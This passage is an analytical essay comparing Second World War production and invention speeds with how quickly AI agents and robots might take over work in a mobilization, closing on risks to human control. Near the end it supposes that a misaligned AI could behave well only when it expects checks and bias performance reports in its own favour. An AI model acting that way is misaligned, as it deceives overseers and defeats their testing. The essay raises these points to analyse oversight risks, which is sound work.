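Familiar science and components seem to matter more for speed than a finished design, although a mature design is the most obvious explanation. Consolidated had designed the B-24 before Ford broke ground, and withholding extended a deduction that payroll offices already made. But the Mark 14 also had a finished design, and it did not work. Nobody had designed anything like Colossus before 1943, yet it was at work within a year. Its engineers had long experience with valves and had just built similar parts for another machine.

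Idle labour and plant helped the United States, which still had five million unemployed at the end of 1941. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) put American metalworking output in 1938 at 61 percent of its 1929 level. By 1944 it was 3.8 times the 1929 level, so recovery from the Depression would account for about an eighth of the increase. The Soviet Union had no visible unemployment and lost much of its industry to the German invasion. Yet Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, puts its arms output within 5 percent of its wartime peak by the end of 1942. He thinks Soviet industry did have a hidden reserve, because it was using its workers and machines badly.

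The American ban on car production shows the value of being able to stop competing civilian production, but Germany also cut civilian consumption sharply and gained much less from it. In a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*, the historian Richard Overy reports that German consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, compared with 13 percent in Britain. Yet Britain, with a smaller economy, made more of almost every major class of weapon in the first three years of the war.

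A single buyer who bore the risk clearly mattered for arms plants, which car makers would not build with their own money. Penicillin is a partial exception. Gross and Sampat describe how OSRD's medical committee persuaded Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to work on production at their own expense, which they did for patriotic or competitive reasons. Officials found the companies equipment, passed information between them and arranged protection from antitrust law. Public money later helped to build the large plants.

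The designers of the proximity fuze benefited from quick measurement because they could test each change by firing the fuze from a gun. The builders of the atomic bomb could measure many of its parts, but they had no complete weapon to test until three weeks before Hiroshima. The Navy could also have tested the Mark 14 torpedo quickly, but it put the tests off.

Fighter Command built an organization around radar, and the warning from Opana was useless without one. Other inventions fitted into existing organizations. A hospital that already gave injections, for example, could give penicillin. Gross and Sampat point out that military medicine could absorb new drugs fairly easily, while radar required trained operators and changes in strategy.

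Of the seven common features, tolerance of waste and error fits the cases least well. The Navy accepted a fuze that worked 52 percent of the time, and the atomic programme paid for methods it later dropped. But the malaria drug atabrine, on sale before the war, spread only after doctors had removed doubts about it. The Army needed it badly after Japan seized Java in 1942 and cut off nearly all American supplies of quinine. Soldiers avoided it because it discoloured the skin, upset the stomach and was rumoured to reduce virility, and generals hesitated to force them to take it. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply. The Navy saved time by accepting the fuze's known failure rate, but it lost time with the torpedo because it did not know how often the weapon failed.

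Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions that often occurred together. Existing knowledge comes closest to being a necessary condition, since every device that reached scale used prewar science or components. Spare capacity and a ban on civilian production appear to have helped heavy industry but to have been largely irrelevant to a machine like Colossus.

### Three kinds of speed

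People use "wartime speed" to describe making more of an existing product, putting it to a new use, or inventing something. These can happen years apart, as they did with penicillin. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and an Oxford laboratory purified the active substance ten years later. In 1942 American companies made about 40 million units a month, enough to treat 40 people at the usual estimate of a million units per patient. In June 1944 they made 117.5 billion units, enough for about 117,500 people, and a year later nearly 650 billion. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

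OSRD's attempt to synthesize penicillin involved nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Some scientists had promised results within months, but the attempt failed. The research did contribute to useful semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

The malaria programme had a similar result. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One of them, chloroquine, became a very important treatment after the war but arrived too late for the troops, who relied on atabrine.

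Putting existing tools and methods to new use could be very fast when it required only an order, as with the larger convoys of 1943. It was slower when it required a new part, such as the firing device that let depth charges explode at 25 feet.

The war made the greatest difference in mass production. American penicillin output rose almost 3,000-fold in about two years, and military aircraft output rose sixteenfold in four. No single number measures the speed of invention, but the war evidently did much less to shorten the search for things that nobody yet knew how to make. It produced some inventions, including the cavity magnetron and Colossus, but Vannevar Bush chose projects that could help win the current war. He preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because the bomb was more likely to be ready in time.

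### Missing failures and a missing comparison

The best-known cases are well known largely because they worked. OSRD signed more than 2,500 contracts, and popular histories repeatedly discuss a handful of them. A project that never produces anything, such as the abandoned American codebreaking machine Freak, has no date of first use, so it is left out of any average of lead times.

Failures were common in ordinary production too, though lists of wartime achievements rarely include them. In mid-1943 the German aviation ministry told the aircraft maker Henschel to prepare to build the Me 410, a heavy fighter. When Henschel had almost finished converting its plant, the ministry withdrew the order. The company went back to building its old bomber, which the government cancelled the following year.

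The other difficulty is that we cannot observe how these technologies would have developed without the war. Work on penicillin was already progressing in 1939, and some company would probably have learned to make it in quantity. The war held it back in Britain, where the Oxford team could not get drug companies to produce enough even for human tests. The United States then gave it a priority it would hardly have had in peacetime.

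Some of the speed may also have come from drawing scientists away from other research. Gross and Sampat find that wartime funding permanently shifted American invention toward the technologies OSRD had supported. This does not show that other fields lost out, but scientists who worked on radar for four years were unavailable for other research during that time.

Comparing countries gives a partial check. Another is to see whether the pace changed when a new policy or minister supposedly made the difference. Germany is the best-known example.

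### The German armaments drive under Speer

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942, and by his ministry's index, arms output more than tripled by July 1944. Historians long credited his reforms for the increase. He reduced the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, dropped unnecessary polishing and painting, made companies share their methods, and paid them fixed prices instead of reimbursing their costs. By one post-war estimate, the workforce grew only 30 percent, which would mean output per worker more than doubled.

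*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) shows that the index exaggerated Speer's success. It started from January and February 1942, when output was unusually low, so it left out the growth between 1938 and 1940. It also included weapons from occupied countries and counted repaired aircraft as new.

The three historians examined the annual audits of seven companies that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. Output per worker grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941, but by only 3.5 and 3.7 percent in Speer's first two years. Building a Ju 88 bomber took 100,000 hours of work in October 1939. By August 1941, before Speer took office, the average at three companies had fallen 85 percent, to 15,317 hours. The aviation ministry had introduced fixed prices in 1937 and concentrated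 production on a few types in 1938.

Slower growth after 1941 does not prove that Speer achieved nothing, because learning curves flatten with experience anyway. The aircraft industry is also an imperfect test of his reforms, since he did not control it directly until March 1944. But Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the whole arms industry and also found no break in 1942. The exceptional year was 1941, when both output and productivity fell.

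Much of the later growth came from additional workers and machines. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) find that investment in aircraft plants was especially high early in the war. Many of the workers were forced labourers. Harrison counts 3.5 million foreign labourers and prisoners of war in German war production by 1944, a third of the munitions workforce. At Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, 53 percent of manual workers in March 1944 were concentration-camp prisoners.

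Harrison also fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's war production to compare how quickly countries approached their peak output. The American and Soviet build-ups, and the British ones in both world wars, were about equally steep. German output rose so gradually that the curve hardly fitted. In his view, Speer at most returned output to its 1939–40 trend after it stagnated in 1941.

Overy accepts that Germany invested heavily from the late 1930s, but he does not think steady learning explains its record. Germany had more steel, coal and aluminium than Britain but made fewer weapons until 1942. He blames disorganized planning and officers who kept demanding technical changes, and thinks Germany finally used its resources better in 1944.

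The two views are partly compatible, because factories can improve every year and still perform badly for their size. The audits are strong evidence against a sudden miracle in aircraft production, and Overy's comparison with Britain is a good reason to doubt that German industry was well run before 1942.

Japan's aircraft production also grew rapidly, from 306 airframes a month in January 1939 to 2,541 in May 1944. Tetsuji Okazaki, in another chapter of Broadberry and Harrison, attributes much of the increase at Mitsubishi's Nagoya works to outside suppliers. The part of the works that built Army airframes had 4 outside suppliers in 1937 and 204 in 1944. Bombing and an earthquake later destroyed much of this network, and production collapsed.

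## How fast AI could take over economic and administrative work in a mobilization

No country has yet mobilized its economy around AI, so any estimate of how fast AI could take over work in a war has to combine the wartime record with assumptions about a very different technology. The case for a fast takeover of desk work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mobilization removes most legal and commercial resistance to a new technology.
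2. After that, the speed of adoption depends on plant, tools and training.
3. AI for desk work runs on computers that are already installed, and copying a model takes almost no time.
4. AI could therefore spread through offices faster than radar or heavy bombers spread through the armed forces.

This argument applies well to drafting and checking documents, but less well to work that depends on old databases or commits a government to spend money.

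### What an order can remove

Compulsion worked on American carmakers partly because none would convert its plants until its rivals did. Offices have a similar problem. A ministry cannot fully automate invoice processing while thousands of suppliers send invoices in different formats, and no supplier gains much by changing alone. A wartime government could require them all to use one format.

Some forecasters think resistance does little to slow AI adoption, even in peacetime. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their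 institutions to approve it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect slower change, cite a very different figure in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors, and both are now old. Neither reliably measures how many decisions doctors have handed over to AI.

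The law reserves some decisions for people, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes. In American federal procurement, only an authorized contracting officer can commit the government to a contract. A government in a hurry might keep that rule, because an officer can approve contracts that AI agents have prepared. An officer who signed 500 of them in an eight-hour day would have about 58 seconds for each, so AI would have made most of the judgements even though a person signed every contract.

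### Old systems and scattered records

The premise that factories, tools and training determine how fast a mobilization can go is more accurate for bomber production than for office work. Some wartime technologies had other problems. The main bottleneck for Chain Home, Britain's radar network, was handling the reports, and the US Mark 14 torpedo was not tested realistically. Office work has similar problems because one task usually depends on many others.

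AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* gives the peacetime example of AT&T, the American telephone company, which was slow to replace its switchboard operators with automatic equipment. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross found that nearly every other activity in the business depended on how operators connected calls, so the company had to adapt those activities too. At first the new equipment was profitable only in larger markets. A wartime order could have made AT&T ignore the cost, but its engineers would still have had to rearrange the rest of the system.

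An AI agent that buys spare parts might need stock records, a budget, the supplier's history and a payment system, all belonging to different offices. *The Future of Opex in the Agent Economy*, by the consulting firm Bain, describes companies where every new data source needs another approval, and where someone has to specify every field before an agent can connect to an old system. Bain sells advice on such problems, so it has a reason to stress them. But even ChatGPT, a chat tool without access to payments, took 203 days to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI announced it.

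A capable enough agent might need no special connection to old systems, because it could log in and use the same screens as a clerk. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. This is the best reply to the point about old systems, and if Binder is right, connecting them would take much less work. But the argument relies on AI that does not yet exist. Binder says current systems are not close to AGI and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

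### Copies, chips and mistakes

The premise about copying is the strongest of the three. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, points out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, while a factory would need years to make millions of robots. None of the wartime technologies could be copied this quickly. Each new radar station needed its own towers and crew, and each new Bombe took BTM a week or more to build.

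The computers on office desks are only part of the equipment, though, because the models usually run on chips in data centres. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has already said that the Pentagon lacks capacity. A government could order data centres to serve ministries before other customers. This would be much faster than retooling a car plant, because the same chips can process a shopper's question one minute and a procurement officer's the next. But intelligence agencies, weapons designers and AI researchers would want the same chips, and somebody would have to ration them, as the War Production Board rationed copper.

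Copying a model also copies its faults. If every office uses the same one, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, just as every Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep. Rarer faults take longer to find. If reviewers check a random sample of about 3,000 contracts that agents have processed and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that such mistakes occur in fewer than one in 1,000 contracts. At an hour per contract, 20 reviewers could do this in about a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 contracts without finding a serious mistake, which would take more than eight years.

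A few weeks of checking is therefore enough to learn whether agents are useful, but not whether they can safely handle the largest contracts unsupervised. The calculation also holds only if agents behave the same way after the test. A misaligned system that behaved well whenever it expected a check could pass the test no matter how many contracts the reviewers read.

### The case for slow adoption

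In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and a guide to it (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They describe four stages that a technology goes through: researchers develop a new capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn what it is good for, and organizations and laws adapt to it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that better AI does little to speed up the last one.

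Their main point about current statistics is that access is different from use. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. The AI Futures Project quotes a passage from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is from August 2024, and use has grown since, but GenAI.mil has a similar gap between the number of people who have tried it and the number who use it almost every day.

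They also argue that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already made the easy savings. Their example of a real bottleneck is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in not modernizing it.

War would weaken some of these barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor say the last stage is slow partly because it requires many people to act together, and wartime governments were good at forcing people to do that. But air traffic control suggests that government authority isn't enough. A federal agency runs it in the United States, so the government has had the authority to modernize it all along. It lacked money, agreement and a safe way to change the system while aircraft were using it. A war might supply the money and agreement.

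Their argument does not assume slow progress in AI, so a laboratory breakthrough does not refute it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself in a repeating cycle. The evidence from inside Anthropic is therefore more relevant to their dispute with the AI Futures Project than any count of chatbot users.

In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can learn, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that AI might still be too unreliable in 2029 for work where even rare failures are unacceptable, and that current systems should not control government decisions.

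Part of the statement is already out of date. It predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Binder notes that by August 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. The statement's warning about reliability has held up better, because proofs are unusually easy to check, while a bad contract may go unnoticed until the goods fail to arrive.

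### An illustrative estimate for procurement contracts

Suppose a defence ministry at war orders its offices to use AI agents for routine purchases. The agents would write the specifications, compare bids, prepare contracts and follow up on deliveries. The work counts as taken over when agents handle most routine contracts and people review only a sample. All the durations below are assumptions.

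| Stage | Low (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a model and secure computing capacity | 1 | 7 |
| Connect it to contract, budget and payment records | 3 | 18 |
| Change the rules on who may decide | 1 | 9 |
| Run a trial alongside existing staff | 3 | 12 |
| Extend it to all offices and train staff | 2 | 12 |
| Total, if the first three stages run at the same time | 8 | 42 |

Only the seven months for approval has a direct precedent, the slow addition of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. One total matches the eight months that the Controlled Materials Plan took to reach full use, and another is close to Willow Run's forty months, but these similarities are a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

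Connecting the records accounts for 15 of the 34 months between the low and high totals, more than extending the system (10) or the trial (9). Faster approval would save no time in either the low or the high case, because the ministry would still be waiting for the connections. A board that waives security rules would therefore do little to speed up this project unless it also made the old databases usable. Even cutting the connection work from 18 months to 3 would save only 9 months in the high case, because the ministry would then have to wait for the rule changes.

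A ministry could also save three to twelve months by skipping the trial. This would be tempting in a war, because the trial is the only stage that delays a system that already appears to work. The Navy skipped the equivalent stage with the Mark 14 torpedo.

A ministry might come to depend on AI agents before they reached every office. If agents took on a surge of work like the American war contracts of early 1942, the ministry's existing staff would be too few to take over that work, even if none of them had left.

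### Physical work and robots

Robots need factories, so wartime production figures apply much more directly to them than to software. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts world production of humanoid robots in 2025 at about 16,000. Most went to research or marketing because they could do little useful work.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimates how fast robot production could grow once robots can do many physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing some 135 billion kilograms. If car factories switched to making 80-kilogram robots and produced half as much by weight, they could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching it might take less than five years, citing the wartime conversion of car companies. He expects it to take much longer without the car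 factories. If output started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would take about 17 years to reach a billion.

American aircraft output grew about 55 to 100 times in the five years from 1939, depending on the starting figure. One reader cited American combat aircraft in a reply that forecast much faster growth for humanoid robots. If a country treated the robots as the key to winning a war, the reader wrote, production might grow tenfold each year and go from 10,000 to a billion in five years, an increase of 100,000 times.

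| Growth each year | Basis | Robots a year after five years | Years to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | The reader's guess | 1 billion | 5 |
| 4 times | American heavy bombers, 1940–44 | 10 million | 8 |
| 2.5 times | American military aircraft, higher estimate | 980,000 | 13 |
| 2.2 times | American military aircraft, lower estimate | 520,000 | 15 |
| 2 times | Todd's slower case | 320,000 | 17 |

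Output did grow roughly tenfold in single years, with American tank output rising twelvefold in 1941 and heavy bomber output eightfold in 1942. Both started from very low levels, and their growth soon slowed. The reader's own description of aircraft production was similar, with a tenfold rise in the first year or two and roughly a doubling each year after that. Two years of tenfold growth and three of doubling would take robot output from 10,000 to 8 million, less than a hundredth of the forecast.

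Weight is also a poor measure of how many robots a car factory could make, because a humanoid has far more precise joints than a car. Denain and Rivière looked at each component and found that the tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought every suitable reducer in the world, current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A billion robots a year would require about 2,000 times as many reducers.

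If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though an existing American car plant can be retooled in six to ten months. Their estimates assume that people manage the expansion, and they don't account for robots helping to build other robots.

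Forecasts of much faster growth rely on those two things. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of an "industrial explosion". In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by doubling each worker's productivity, tripling that of firms, and doubling the number of manual workers as people leave desk jobs. In the second stage, robots in fully automatic factories build more robots. The third uses very small machines, which could copy themselves faster than the robots.

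They estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. American manufacturing produces goods worth roughly half its physical capital each year, so it could in principle double that capital in about two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this time. Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make, and the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks or days. If the growth rate doubled after every third doubling of the robot stock, the first 18 doublings would take just under six years, and the last three of those would take about 11 days each.

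That acceleration depends on costs falling quickly as production grows. Forethought assumes that they halve after one to five doublings of production. In the wartime data that Lafond and colleagues collected, unit costs fell by only 4 percent per doubling, so halving them would take 17 doublings. Labour per unit fell by 14 percent per doubling, which gives about five. Both figures exclude savings that came with time, and robot makers might learn faster than arms makers did. Forethought calls its own work a rough research note. A doubling in about a year is a reasonable guess for factories that need no workers, but the later acceleration is much more speculative.

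Binder reaches a similar first figure by a different method. Using American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, he calculates how fast the economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers and reinvest most of its output. He finds that it could double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. But starting from today's economy, he expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation alone would need about four years to double.

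A few years' delay in adoption matters in a war, because robots could arrive after the fighting is over. The Second World War in Europe lasted less than six years. Binder calls such a delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is fair for a forecast covering the whole century.

One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between the first robot with all the necessary human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. *AI 2027* argues that Ford took about three years to get its Willow Run plant to produce a bomber an hour, so superintelligent AI might make a similar change in one. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, describes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* but admits to being sceptical. Much of Ford's time went on tooling, hiring and design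 changes. Superintelligent managers could probably shorten all of these, but nobody has any evidence about how much.

AI could therefore take over a large share of desk work within the length of a war, while people still did most of the physical work. It might also plan physical work and instruct the workers long before it could replace them.

### What speed would mean for control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. People have this influence partly through explicit choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government needs them less,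 and strikes and protests lose much of their force. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions correctly.

Much of the argument concerns officials, who apply the law with some discretion, and police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI partly because it would not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. They also expect competition between states to push governments to give AI more authority. War would increase that pressure.

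The Second World War made the American government depend on far more of its citizens as soldiers, taxpayers and volunteers, but a mobilization built on AI might need fewer people as it grew. Binder compares such a government to states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore the public because they do not need its taxes.

However, the American government gave up most of its wartime controls soon after the war. If voters and businesses could take back that much power then, they might also take it back from AI. Critics also question whether gradual disempowerment would continue long enough to become irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of it assume uninterrupted technical progress. A war could interrupt that progress, for example by cutting off the supply of advanced chips.

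The comparison with 1945 is weaker than it looks, because people wanted to end those controls and could easily return to their old work. The car companies still had managers and workers who had built cars four years earlier, customers were waiting, and anyone could see whether cars were being built again. An AI system that processes contracts quickly and cheaply would be more like withholding income tax from wages, which continued after the war, than like rationing.

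Taking back judgement would also require people who still knew how to exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, so the shortage could begin before AI takes over the work. Suppose an office of 500 people handled 100,000 contracts a year before the war. During the war, AI agents handle a million a year and the staff shrinks to 100. At the prewar rate, people would need a staff of 5,000 to do the same work. If the office could train 500 people a year, adding the other 4,900 would take almost ten years, even if nobody left.

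Returning the work to people would be easier after the war because the volume of contracts would fall. At the old level of 100,000, the office would need only 400 more people and could train them in a year. Whether delegation is reversible therefore depends partly on whether the extra work ends with the emergency. Munitions orders ended, but many other tasks given to AI, such as checking tax returns or benefit claims, would continue.

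Officials would also have to notice that something was wrong. It would be harder to spot an agency making slightly worse decisions each year than a car factory making no cars, especially if AI systems also wrote the reports on the agency's performance. If those systems were misaligned, they could bias the reports in their own favour. A government could reduce this risk by keeping some offices running without AI, to train staff and to compare their decisions with those of the AI agents. It would have to protect those offices from the start, because in a war other departments would want their experienced staff.
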